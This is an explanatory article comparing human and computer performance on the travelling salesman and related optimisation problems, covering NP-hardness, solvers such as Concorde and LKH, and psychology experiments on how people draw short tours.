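# Human and computer performance on high-dimensional optimisation and planning problems

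## What does it mean to compare people with computers on an optimisation problem?

Optimisation is the search for the best choice from many options, given a rule that scores each one. Planning is the part of optimisation in which the choice is a sequence of actions, so both the actions and their order matter. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists running errands, cooking a meal, packing a suitcase and organising a working day as everyday examples. Companies face larger problems when they assign crews or schedule machines. For decades researchers have given people and computer programs the same problems, in psychology laboratories and factories and, more recently, in online games and programming contests. Either can do better, but a result means little unless we know which program was used and how performance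 was measured.

### Variables, scores and candidate solutions

In the standard formulation, which Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel set out in *Convex Optimization*, a solver chooses values for decision variables. An objective function gives each choice a single score, such as cost or distance, which the solver tries to minimise or maximise. Constraints rule some choices out. The search space is the set of all candidate solutions. An instance is a problem with all its numbers filled in. For example, "find the shortest round trip" is a problem, and a particular map of 50 cities is an instance of it.

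That round-trip task, the travelling salesman problem, is the standard example in both psychology and computer science. The solver must visit every city exactly once and return to the start, travelling as short a distance as possible. A common encoding uses one decision variable per pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. The task is easy to understand, and a computer can score a tour by adding up the lengths of its links.

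The difficulty is the number of possible tours, which grows rapidly with the number of cities. With n cities and a fixed starting city, the other n − 1 cities can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, where (n − 1)! means (n − 1) × (n − 2) × ... × 1. That counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. There are 12 tours for 5 cities, 181,440 for 10 and about 40 billion for 15, as Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) note in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*.

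The number of possible plans grows in much the same way. If 10 actions are possible at every step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. In real problems, the number of possible actions varies from step to step. The Soma Cube, for example, is a puzzle of seven pieces that fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) estimates that a position has about 29 legal moves on average, with the number falling steeply as the cube fills up.

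### Four towns on a road

Four towns lie on a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, −1.5 and 4. A traveller starts at 0 and always drives to the nearest town not yet visited. The town at 1 is 1 km away and the town at −1.5 is 1.5 km away, so the traveller goes to 1 first. From there, the town at −1.5 is 2.5 km away and the town at 4 is 3 km away, so the traveller drives to −1.5 next. The last town, at 4, is then 5.5 km away, and returning to 0 adds 4 km. The whole trip is 1 + 2.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 13 km.

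No round trip can be shorter than 11 km, because it has to cover the 5.5 km between the two outermost towns once in each direction. The trip 0, 1, 4, −1.5 and home is exactly 11 km, so it is the shortest possible. The nearest-town rule produces a trip 2 km longer. The optimality gap, which expresses this difference as a percentage of the best solution, is 2/11, or 18%.

With four towns there are only three different tours. Two are 11 km long, and the rule produces the third, which is longer. The first two choices each save half a kilometre, but they force a long final leg that adds more than they saved. On large random maps, the same rule gives tours that are on average about 25% longer than the shortest possible.

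Finding the 11 km trip and proving that no trip is shorter took separate pieces of reasoning. Both are trivial with four towns, but on large instances the proof can take thousands of times more computation than finding the tour.

### What NP-hard does and does not imply

The travelling salesman problem belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that solves every instance exactly in polynomial time. Here, polynomial time means a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of cities. Most mathematicians expect that no such method exists. The conditions "every instance" and "exactly" both matter, though popular accounts tend to omit them.

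Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* distinguishes finding a method that quickly solves every example from finding the shortest route through one given set of 100,000 cities. NP-hardness concerns the general method. Checking all 2.6 × 10^19 tours of 22 cities one by one, at 800 million a second, would take roughly 1,000 years. A newspaper once reported this as the time a laptop would need to find the best route, but no serious program checks every tour. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998* site, a team that included William Cook of Waterloo and Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved in 2025 that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

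If a tour need not be exactly optimal, polynomial-time methods can guarantee one that is not too much longer. When going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, a method known since the 1970s produces tours at most 3/2 of the optimal length. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reports that the best improvement on that guarantee so far is about 10^−34. It also cites a result that guaranteeing a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the optimum, or about 0.8%, is NP-hard. But that result concerns the worst instances possible with such distances. For points on a flat map, which psychologists nearly always use, polynomial-time methods can guarantee any desired closeness to the optimum, and ordinary programs usually get much closer than their guarantees require.

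Good solvers do not make NP-hard problems easy. *np hard does not mean easy*, an essay that draws on its author's experience at Google, criticises readers who call such problems "basically solved" because good solvers exist. It also says that packing and scheduling problems are very common in practice, whereas hardly anyone seems to need travelling salesman tours. Comparisons between people and computers may therefore not generalise to other problems, since so many of them use the travelling salesman problem, which is unusually well understood.

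The difficulty of a problem also depends on more than its number of variables. Boyd and colleagues separate easy problems from hard ones by whether they are convex. A cost function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function is bowl-shaped, so a solver that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. Standard methods reliably solve convex problems with tens of thousands of variables, and some versions run in milliseconds during rocket landings. The same methods can fail on a nonconvex problem with far fewer variables.

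### Exact solvers, heuristics and learned systems

"The computer" in these comparisons can mean several very different things. One is an exact solver, which finds the best solution and proves that it is the best. Concorde, the program behind the Korean proof, starts from a relaxed problem in which a tour may use a fraction of a link, say half of one road and half of another. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its answer is never longer than the shortest real tour, so it gives a lower bound. Concorde then adds rules that every real tour obeys but the current fractional answer breaks, which raises the bound. When this stops making progress, the program splits the problem into tours that use a certain link and tours that do not, and works on each part separately. The proof is complete when the bound equals the length of a known tour. In the four-town example, the remark about covering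 5.5 km twice gave the lower bound.

A heuristic looks for a good solution without proving that it is the best. The nearest-town rule is a very simple heuristic. Better ones use local search, which improves a complete solution by repeated small changes. In the 13 km trip, replacing the links 1 to −1.5 and 4 to 0 with the links 1 to 4 and −1.5 to 0 gives an 11 km trip in one step. Helsgaun's program LKH is a highly refined local-search heuristic. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* log records that Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds' walking within an hour of receiving the Korean data. By the next day, after merging 47 tours, he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, which turned out to be optimal. The first tour was about 0.09% too long. Proving that the second was optimal took far longer, at three months and, by the team's rough estimate, 44 years of processor time.

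Learned systems get their skill from data or from practice. Yan and colleagues trained a Pointer Network, a neural network that takes the coordinates of the cities as input and outputs an order in which to visit them. They trained versions of it on optimal tours, on human tours, and by rewarding short tours. They also used it to generate up to 100 tours for a map and kept the shortest, so part of even a learned system's score may come from search.

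Language models are harder to classify because they are used in different ways. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization*, sort recent work by whether the model assists mathematical programming, assists heuristics or solves the whole problem itself. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models two kinds of task in stock control, queueing networks and the choice of which products to offer. In one, the model received a single instance and returned a solution. In the other, it received only a description of the problem class and returned an algorithm, which Baek ran on instances the model had not seen. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all instances, even when it had to commit to an algorithm in advance. The two tasks call for different human comparisons,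 because a person drawing a route on a screen is solving a single instance, while the natural comparison for a model that writes algorithms is a programmer.

How well people compare with computers depends at least as much on the choice of algorithm as on the people's skill. In the travelling salesman problem, human tours are about 10% longer than the optimum, according to Yan and colleagues. That compares well with the nearest-town rule but poorly with Concorde, which finds the optimal tour.

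### Quality, time and trials

Most studies score the quality of the solution, usually by the optimality gap, which requires the best possible score or a good estimate of it. Dry and colleagues estimated the optimal tours with simulated annealing, a form of local search that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a dead end. Such an estimate can be longer than the true optimum but never shorter, and any excess makes the human solver look better than they were. If the true optimum is 100, the estimate 102 and the person's tour 110, the reported gap is 7.8% when it should be 10%. An exact solver avoids this problem on small instances, which is why Yan's group used one called Concorde.

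Time is harder to compare, because a person's time includes physical movement as well as thinking. In the experiment by Dry's group, 40 participants drew tours with a computer mouse, and five others traced finished tours as fast as they could. Subtracting the tracing time gave an estimate of the time spent deciding. Each extra city added about 1.7 seconds to the total time and about 1.1 seconds to the decision time, so mouse movement accounted for over a third of the increase. The participants who drew tours had no time limit and were told to make the tour short, so their times are a poor guide to how fast they could have been. Processor time can be ambiguous too, since the 44 years for the Korean tour is the combined time of many processors working over three months.

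Counting trials makes sense when each trial takes a lot of time or money. A black-box function is an objective function that a solver can learn about only by trying inputs and seeing their scores. In *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) tuned the 47 settings of a widely used optimisation program, which had to be run again for every trial. Their method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far, then tries an input where the model predicts a high score or where its prediction is very uncertain. Counting trials leaves out the computation between them, as well as any thinking a human contestant does before submitting a guess. A program that needs a million trials may therefore win on time but lose badly on the number of trials, so the experimenter's limit on time or trials can decide the winner.

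### Two senses of "high-dimensional"

"High-dimensional" literally means that a problem has many decision variables. For a black-box function, testing 10 values of one variable takes 10 trials, but testing every combination of ten variables with 10 values each takes ten billion.

The other meaning is the number of independent directions in the search space that affect the score, which Hutter and colleagues call the effective dimension. In their definition, each input to a function f of D variables is split into a part u, which lies in a flat subspace, and a part v at right angles to that subspace. If f(u + v) = f(u) for every input, v has no effect on the score. The effective dimension is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace for which this holds. The directions need not be single variables. For example, a score that depends only on the sum of a hundred settings has an effective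 dimension of 1.

A low effective dimension helps even a solver that does not know which directions matter. Suppose a score has two variables but depends only on the second. A search along the diagonal, where the two variables are equal, covers every value of the second and so finds the best score. Hutter's group proved more generally that, with probability 1, a random subspace with at least as many dimensions as the effective dimension contains a match for the score of every point in the full space. Their method could therefore handle problems with a billion variables, nearly all of them irrelevant.

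Few real problems are this simple. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) treats the idea as a convenient abstraction and does not claim that practical objectives fit it exactly. In *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension*, Qian, Shu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition, under which ignoring the unimportant directions may change the score by up to a small amount ε. They also stress that the effective dimension is usually unknown beforehand. A search can therefore use too few dimensions and miss the optimum, or use too many and waste trials.

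This definition does not capture what makes a map of cities simple for people. Fifty cities have 1,225 possible links between them, and each link is a decision variable. Tour length is a weighted sum of these variables, so its effective dimension is formally 1, but the problem is still hard because the chosen links must form a single round trip. The map helps people because all 1,225 distances come from 50 points on a flat sheet, where they can see clusters and outlying points at a glance. They can also see when a tour crosses itself, and uncrossing it always makes it shorter.

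A program such as Concorde can solve a travelling salesman problem from a table of distances, but a person given the table instead of a map loses almost everything they rely on. The difference is even greater for the Soma Cube. People can solve it with blocks in their hands, but not as the equivalent logical formula, which has more than 150,000 clauses. Kardeş and colleagues remark that even with careful benchmarks it is far from obvious "whether humans and computers are really solving the same problems".

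## How close do people come to the shortest route?

In most experiments on flat maps with up to 120 points, people's tours are on average about 4% to 11% longer than the shortest tour. The gap grows with the number of points, and people who work quickly seem to do worse. The experiments differed in how maps were chosen and what was rewarded, so the figures mean little without knowing how each experiment was designed.

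An early study, *An experimental comparison of human schedulers and heuristic algorithms* (Hill, 1982), was motivated by delivery rounds for laundries, couriers and the mail. It compared untrained schedulers with seven heuristics on problems of 10 to 80 customers. Later studies measure how much longer people's tours are than the shortest tour, so their results do not depend on which programs are used for comparison.

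### Experiments with 10 to 120 points

In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod published two experiments that started much of the later research. In the first, 45 people drew tours on seven maps of 10 points. In the second, 20 people did the same on seven maps of 20 points. The instructions allowed at most five minutes per map. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that the average tour was 3.8% longer than the optimum with 10 points and 6.3% longer with 20.

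The average participant in MacGregor and colleagues' study produced longer tours than cheapest insertion, one of three heuristics used for comparison. This heuristic starts with a loop around the outermost points and adds the inner points one at a time, always choosing the insertion that lengthens the loop least. Its tours were 0.9% too long on six of the 10-point maps and 4.1% too long on the 20-point maps. People clearly beat the nearest-town rule, whose tours averaged 6.0% and 11.5% too long over all possible starting points. MacGregor and colleagues stress that the best human tours beat all three heuristics, but this compares the best of 45 or 20 people with programs that mostly produced a single tour per map.

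The same researchers also had results from larger maps, some of them much worse. On a map of 48 points, 103 people drew tours with an average length of 606, and the best was 553. The shortest tour cannot be longer than 553, so the average gap was at least 9.6%. On a map of 100 points, eight undergraduates averaged 31,700 and the best managed 23,788, so the average gap was at least 33%. One student's tour was more than twice as long as the best, but the average gap is still at least 20% without it. Eight people and one map are limited evidence, but they show that the average gap is not always near 10%.

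Dry and colleagues tested sizes from 10 to 120 points more systematically. They generated thousands of random maps and kept 20 of each size, all typical in the number of points on the outer boundary and in how often the possible links cross. Each of the 40 participants drew one tour at every size and was told how far it was from the estimated optimum. The gap grew with the number of points and levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 points. Total time was close to 1.712n + 6.29 seconds for n points, or 212 seconds for 120 points. Subtracting tracing time by the same method leaves about 131 of those seconds for deciding.

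By far the largest dataset comes from Yan and colleagues, who ran the task as an online game inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat in 2023. It contains 150,000 maps and more than 20 million tours by 1,107 players, or nearly 19,000 tours per player. Players had two seconds per city, or 48 seconds for the largest maps, and received no feedback on the length of their tours. They were told to be accurate, but their pay depended on how many blocks of 40 maps they completed, so they had a financial incentive only to be quick.

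| Cities | Average gap | Gap of the best tour by any player | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 3.5 s |
| 12 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 4.3 s |
| 15 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.3 s |
| 19 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 6.7 s |
| 24 | 11.0% | 0.3% | 8.7 s |

These players were much faster than the people in the laboratory. For 10 points, the formula from Dry's group gives 23 seconds, compared with 3.5 in the game. The players were also less accurate, with gaps of 6.2% and 9.8%, compared with 3.8% and 6.3% for MacGregor and Ormerod's participants on maps of about the same sizes. Haste is the most likely explanation, though the maps also differed, and the participants drew by hand while the players tapped on a screen.

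The third column of the table reflects group performance more than individual performance. Each map had about 139 human tours, and the shortest was nearly always optimal or very close to it. A program would need a similar number of attempts for a fair comparison.

In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let individual participants try the same map repeatedly with feedback and found a significant improvement, which they describe as the first demonstration of its kind. The links people kept from one attempt to the next showed that they could to some extent tell good links from bad ones, as effective heuristics do when they change only the weak parts of a tour. This ability declined with more attempts, and Acuña and Parada suggest that people eventually "ran out of ideas". Averages from single attempts therefore understate what a person can achieve over several,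 though further attempts do not keep helping indefinitely.

### Following the outline or avoiding crossings

People get within about 10% of the shortest tour even though they cannot compare many tours. MacGregor and Ormerod's explanation starts with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around all the points. The shortest tour always visits the points on the hull in their order around the boundary, with detours to the points inside, so a person who can see the outline of the map already has the framework of a good tour.

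Cheapest insertion also uses this framework, but it jumps around the map as it adds points, whereas people usually draw from one point to the next. MacGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a sequential version. The solver imagines the outline, picks a starting point and a direction, and follows the outline. On each side, the solver looks for the inner point that would add the least distance to the route. For a side from i to j and an inner point k, the added distance is d(i,k) + d(k,j) − d(i,j), where d is the distance between two points. If k would add less distance on another side, the solver leaves it for later. Otherwise, the solver detours through k on the way to j.

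Suppose points 1 to 5 lie on the boundary, point 6 is inside near the side from 2 to 3, and point 7 is inside near the side from 5 to 1. Starting at 1 and heading for 2, the solver checks 7 and then 6, but each fits better on another side, so it goes straight to 2. It includes 6 on the way to 3, goes straight to 4 and then 5, and includes 7 on the way back to 1. The tour is 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, 7 and back to 1.

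This model's tours were about as long as people's. On the 48-point map they averaged 602, against 606 for people, although the model's worst tour was 644 and the worst human tour was 697. MacGregor and colleagues suggest that errors in judging distances might explain the wider human range. The match in average length is weak evidence for the model, because any method that gets within about 10% of the optimum will produce tours of similar length, whichever links it uses.

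The order in which people visited the boundary points adds little evidence that they were guided by the outline, because any tour without crossings must visit those points in order. Suppose a tour skips a boundary point by going from its neighbour on one side, perhaps through the interior, to its neighbour on the other. That path divides the map in two, with unvisited points in both parts, and the tour cannot visit them all and return to its start without crossing the path. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of the 455 tours visited the boundary points in order, but 444 had no crossings and so would have done this even if people had ignored the outline. Only the other 11 tours could help distinguish the two explanations, and 5 of those visited the boundary points in order.

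People may simply avoid crossings, which they can spot without knowing about hulls. Uncrossing two links always shortens a tour, because each new link is a straight line that replaces a path with a bend in it. Avoiding crossings cannot be the whole method, though, because a tour can wind back and forth across a map without crossing itself and still be very long.

On the 48-point map, people started 72% of their tours on the hull, although only 29% of the points were there. This suggests that the boundary matters in its own right, because avoiding crossings gives no reason to start at the edge. But people might have a general habit of starting drawings at the edge, so the result does not show that they use the hull to plan the route.

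### Clusters first, details later

A different explanation is that people group the points first. In 2000 Scott Graham, Anupam Joshi and Zygmunt Pizlo proposed what became known as the pyramid model, after the layers of increasingly coarse images that the visual system may form. In the coarsest layer, nearby points blur into three or four large blobs, and the solver can easily find a tour of them. In the next layer each blob splits into smaller ones, which the solver fits into the tour near where the original blob was. This continues until each blob is a single point. The solver never has to compare more than a few options at once, and early decisions about the overall route limit the later ones.

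The model depends on people seeing clusters consistently, and they generally do. Park, Harsch and colleagues asked 42 participants to cluster 56 sets of 15 to 40 points on two occasions, and the two groupings generally agreed well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), people who both clustered the points and drew a tour through them visited every point in one of their own clusters before moving on to the next in 52% of trials.

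That figure is high, given that a single stray link can break the condition. But any short tour tends to visit neighbouring points one after another, so the figure does not prove that people identified the clusters before planning the route. A useful comparison would be how often the shortest tour, or one from a program that doesn't use clusters, follows the same grouping.

*Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity* (Dry, Preiss and Wagemans, 2012) found that people drew better tours on strongly clustered maps than on random ones, and better tours on random maps than on highly regular ones, where there is little to group. *Effects of Cluster Location on Human Performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem* (MacGregor, 2013) kept the amount of clustering constant and varied the cluster's position. People were faster and more accurate when the cluster was near the boundary than when it was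 more central. The position of the clusters may therefore explain part of the advantage of clustered maps in the 2012 study.

That result also suggests that the outline and the clusters both matter, and people could use both. *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract co-written by Pizlo, attributes near-optimal tours to hierarchical clustering followed by refinement from the overall route down to the details. It leaves open how much people also plan ahead. The next section covers maps on which people cannot rely on perception to find a tour.

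### Which models match 20 million human tours?

Yan and colleagues had enough tours to compare models by the routes they produce as well as by length. They measured the similarity between a model's tour and a human tour in five ways and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. One measure is the share of links that the two tours have in common. The others, such as the longest run of cities that both tours visit in the same sequence, depend on the order of the cities or the path through them. For comparison, they also scored a randomly drawn human tour of the same map as if it were a model's.

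Three classic heuristics did worse than the random human tour, which scored 0.547. Nearest neighbour, cheapest insertion from the convex hull and largest-angle insertion from the hull all scored about 0.45. Yan's group conclude that these heuristics capture less of the structure of human tours than one other person's tour does.

This seems right for nearest neighbour, which also did worse on shared links, with 44% against 50% for the random human tour. The two hull methods did better than the human reference on shared links, at 57% and 56%, but worse on the measures that depend on order. Part of their low score on those measures may reflect how the program listed the cities, because an insertion method builds a loop with no natural direction, and the same loop read backwards counts as a very different sequence. The tests also did not include MacGregor's sequential version, the pyramid model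 or a clustering model, so they do not rule these out.

The optimal tours from Concorde scored 0.592, higher than another person's tour. This would be expected if people make different mistakes, because two people who each depart from the shortest tour in their own way will agree with it more than with each other. The elastic net scored about the same, at 0.593. It starts with a small ring in the middle of the map, which the cities pull outward while tension keeps it short, until it passes close to all of them.

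The best model that had not seen human tours was a Pointer Network trained first on optimal tours and then with rewards for short ones. When it generated 100 tours and kept the shortest, it scored 0.600, the same as the best result from a network trained on human tours. Its lead over Concorde was small, and Concorde did slightly better on shared links. The network had a clearer advantage in reproducing mistakes. Human-like tours sometimes cross their own links or depart from the order of the hull, which Concorde and the elastic net never did.

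Yan's group think this suggests that people learn what good tours look like and then mentally compare a few candidates before they start. The timing is consistent with that, since players paused longest before choosing the first city and then tapped through the rest at a fairly steady pace. But people would also pause at the start if they were taking in the outline or grouping the points. The network's training also weakens the analogy. The network learned from the optimal tours of 75,000 maps, while people hardly ever see an optimal tour, and Yan's group can only suggest that people learn from simpler cases where the best route is easier to find.

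### How the standard algorithms compare

People's average gap of 11% is far better than the nearest-town rule's gap of about 25% on large random maps. But a program can beat people using only 2-opt, a simple local search that keeps making two-link swaps, like the one that shortened the four-town trip, until no swap helps. K-Dense's *tsplib heuristic tsp solver*, a write-up from a software vendor, describes a test on five standard instances with 51 to 1,002 cities. A greedy rule built starting tours that were 19% to 31% too long, and 2-opt reduced the excess to between 2.8% and 7.2%. On a 100-city instance the final gap was 5.4%, about half the gap for people at that size in the experiment by Dry's group.

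| Solver | Instances | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing in an app (Yan and colleagues) | 24 cities | 11.0% | 9 seconds |
| People with a mouse (Dry and colleagues) | 70 to 120 random points | about 11% | 2 to 3.5 minutes |
| Nearest neighbour (MacGregor and colleagues) | 20 points | 11.5% | well under a second |
| 2-opt (K-Dense) | 51 to 1,002 cities | 2.8% to 7.2% | grows roughly as the number of cities to the power 3.1 |
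| LKH, first tour (University of Waterloo) | 81,998 bars | 0.09% | within an hour |
| LKH, merged tours (University of Waterloo) | 81,998 bars | 0% | by the next day |
| Concorde, with proof (University of Waterloo) | 81,998 bars | 0% | 3 months |

A plain implementation of 2-opt takes over a thousand times as long when the number of cities grows tenfold. Better implementations save most of that time by considering only links between nearby cities.

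Concorde takes a long time only on enormous instances. On a current computer, it usually finds the shortest tour of 100 random points and proves that it is the shortest in less than a second. The University of Waterloo team reports that Concorde's default settings are typically enough even for a 13,571-stop tour of 7-Eleven shops. That tour is more than a hundred times the size of the largest map in the experiment by Dry's group.

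The Korean tour is the largest road-map instance with a proven optimum. The largest for any kind of distance is a tour of 109,399 stars, measured in straight lines through three-dimensional space. Cook, Helsgaun and their colleagues found this tour and proved that it is the shortest, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* page. They also solved the full catalogue of 119,614 stars, but think it would be cheating to count that as a single instance because 10,215 of the stars form a separate outer rim. The largest instance in the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* table has 1.33 billion stars, and its best known tour is provably at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible.

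The star proof took 127.7 days of processor time, while an earlier proof for 49,687 British pubs, fewer than half as many points, took about 250 years. The number of points is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve exactly.

### Do people solve an NP-hard problem in linear time?

People's solution times grow roughly in proportion to the number of points, but people in these experiments rarely find the shortest tour on the larger maps. At 24 cities, almost no players in the data from Yan and colleagues followed the optimal tour to the end. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but this concerns exact solutions, so the solution times do not show that people can do something in linear time that computers cannot. A tour within about 10% of the shortest length is much easier to find, and 2-opt finds one on ordinary maps without a proof of optimality or an exhaustive search.

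These experiments also used mostly random or typical maps, and much harder flat maps exist. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) presents some on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially with the number of points. The number of rules Concorde must add just to exclude answers made of several separate loops also grows exponentially. The bound from the relaxed problem is already very close to the length of the shortest tour, so Concorde spends its time closing a difference too small to matter to a person satisfied with a tour 10% longer than the shortest.

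The evidence for linear time covers a narrow range of problem sizes. Dry and colleagues fitted several curves to the average times at 12 sizes. For decision time, a straight line and a curve proportional to n ln n fitted about equally well, where n is the number of points and ln is the natural logarithm. A quadratic curve was over 2,000 times less likely than the better of the two. At 120 points the first two curves predict 131 and 139 seconds, which are too close to tell apart. At 1,000 points they would predict 18 and 26 minutes, but the experiment did not include tours of that size.

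Elapsed time also differs from the number of operations, which computer scientists count. Dry's group point out that the visual system may find clusters or the outline of a map in less than a second by processing all the points in parallel. The total amount of processing could then grow faster than linearly while the time a person takes does not.

Even if solution time grows exactly linearly with the number of points, a simple method can produce that growth. A solver could cut a map of random points into blocks of 10 and work through them row by row, finding the best path through each. With the entry and exit points fixed, a block has 8! = 40,320 possible orders. A map of 120 points has 12 blocks, so the solver checks 483,840 orders, whereas the whole map has about 3 × 10^196 tours. Doubling the number of points doubles the number of blocks and so the time. The distance wasted in passing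 between blocks also doubles, so the percentage gap from the shortest route stays about the same. In the experiment by Dry's group, participants' times also grew roughly linearly, and their gap stopped growing.

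## How much depends on how the problem is shown?

The earlier experiments used flat maps on which the cost of travelling between two points was their distance on the screen, so people could see which links had low costs. Psychologists have since weakened that connection while still asking people for the round trip with the lowest total cost. People do almost as well as before when costs stay close to the visible distances, but clearly worse when they do not.

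### City blocks and walls

The mildest change is to measure distance along a street grid, where a traveller can move only horizontally or vertically. Two points 3 blocks apart in one direction and 4 in the other are 5 blocks apart in a straight line but 7 by street. Walwyn and Navarro (2010) compared people's tours under both rules, on maps of several sizes, in *Minimal paths in the city block*. The tours were near-optimal under both rules and slightly better with straight-line distances.

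People could get this result with little adjustment, because someone who ignored the city-block rule would usually still draw a fairly good tour. City-block distance is never more than 1.41 times the straight-line distance, so points that look close are still close under the new rule. Removing a crossing still never makes a tour longer, although it may leave the length unchanged. The participants did take some notice of the rule, because Walwyn and Navarro found systematic differences between the tours under the two rules that fit how each rule measures distance.

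Obstacles can create a much larger gap between how far apart two points look and how far one must travel between them. Suppose two points lie on opposite sides of a wall 10 km long, each half a kilometre from its middle. They are 1 km apart on the map, but the shortest path around the end of the wall is about 10 km. Saalweachter and Pizlo's *Non-Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* reports three experiments on round trips and shortest paths with obstacles. People still found near-optimal solutions when the obstacles were simple and left the overall structure of the problem intact, but not when complex obstacles changed that structure.

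Even with obstacles, the shortest path between two points is never longer than a route through a third, just as with ordinary distances. So people can lose their near-optimal performance even when path lengths keep this property. A more likely reason for the loss is that points on opposite sides of a wall look like one group when they belong in different parts of the tour.

### Paying double to change colour

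In *Investigating the role of the visual system*, Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019) changed the costs by adding only colour to the map. They randomly assigned 91 students to three conditions and gave each student 30 maps of 50 cities, with no feedback. In one condition all the cities were red. In the other two, half the cities were red and half blue, at random. Colour did not affect cost in one of these, but in the other a link between cities of different colours cost twice its length on the screen. The optimal tours came from Concorde.

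| Condition | Students | People's average gap | Pyramid model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 36 | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, no effect on cost | 28 | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, double cost to switch | 27 | 20.7% | 34.5% |

The second condition shows that the colours themselves did not distract people. It was the change in costs that hurt them.

With this rule, a tour that crosses itself can be the best one. Put four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km, alternating red and blue around the edge. Every side joins two colours and counts as 2 km, so the tour around the edge totals 8 km. Each diagonal joins two cities of the same colour and counts as only 1.41 km. A tour made of both diagonals, which cross, and two opposite sides totals 6.83 km, the lowest possible. Typical tours by people who were penalised for switching colours did contain crossings, so these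 people were not just drawing an ordinary short tour.

Sajedinia and colleagues made the pyramid model, which works from coarse clusters down to single points, use screen distances in all three conditions, because they hypothesised that human vision evolved to deal only with distances of that kind. This choice made a poor result in the third condition inevitable, and the result is best read as an estimate of how much ignoring the rule widens the gap. The model's gap rose by about 20 percentage points, while people's rose by 8, less than half as much. Sajedinia and colleagues infer that people have another, less effective way of solving the problem when vision fails.

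The proposed explanation is that the visual system processes the whole image in parallel, so a person can see the groups in a map of 50 points without comparing the points one by one. But working memory holds only a few items. If nearness on the screen is a poor guide to which points to link, the person has to check colours and distances link by link and soon reaches that limit.

People dealt with the colour rule in different ways, which average gaps don't show. Baradaran and colleagues used the same rule in a 2026 experiment, again with 30 problems of 50 cities. Gaps ranged from 3% to 32%, a much wider spread than on ordinary maps. Several participants visited all the cities of one colour and then all those of the other, which takes only two switches, while another participant averaged 22 switches per tour.

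Ignoring the colours and keeping them completely apart both produce poor tours. If the colours are random, a tour that ignores them switches colour on about half of its 50 links, and the penalties raise its total to about 1.5 times its length. Keeping the colours apart means covering the map twice. The shortest tour through random points in a fixed area grows roughly with the square root of their number, so two tours of 25 cities are together about 1.4 times as long as one tour of 50. A good tour falls between these extremes and switches where a red city and a blue one almost touch. People cannot find those places by looking only at spatial clusters or only at colours.

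### What a program loses when the map goes

Concorde works from a table of distances, so doubling some of them requires no change to the program. People depend more on how the problem is drawn, which is the main reason to think that their results on flat maps may not hold when the problem is shown in another way.

Some algorithms also rely on geometry. Convex hull insertion needs an outline to start from, and the elastic net needs a surface on which to stretch its ring. The polynomial-time methods that can guarantee a solution as close to the optimum as desired apply to points on a flat map, not to arbitrary tables of costs.

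Even the weaker guarantee of 3/2 fails under the colour rule. It requires that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct link, and the colour rule can make it shorter. Suppose a red city is 10 km from a blue one, so the direct link counts as 20. If another red city lies on the way, 1 km short of the blue one, the route through it counts as 9 + 2 = 11. An ordinary local search still runs on such a table, but without that guarantee.

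### Same picture, different goal

A picture that helps with one goal may not help with another. In *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short tours, although good general spatial ability might be expected to help equally with both tasks. The points and distances can be the same in each. When looking for long tours, people did worse than the furthest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the most distant unvisited point.

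On short tours people clearly beat nearest neighbour, the mirror image of that rule. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod consider the result consistent with a specific, inherent ability to find short routes. It also fits the grouping account, because knowing which points are close together is little help in choosing which distant points to join. However, part of the reversal may come from the baselines, if always going to the furthest point works better for long tours than always going to the nearest does for short ones.

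Some problems don't involve distances. One is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. It is set on a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. The goal is to find the smallest vertex cover, a selection of points that includes at least one end of every link. In scheduling, the points might be tasks and the links conflicts between them, and the solver wants to remove as few tasks as possible to settle every conflict. The solution depends only on the links, so moving the points around on the page doesn't change it.

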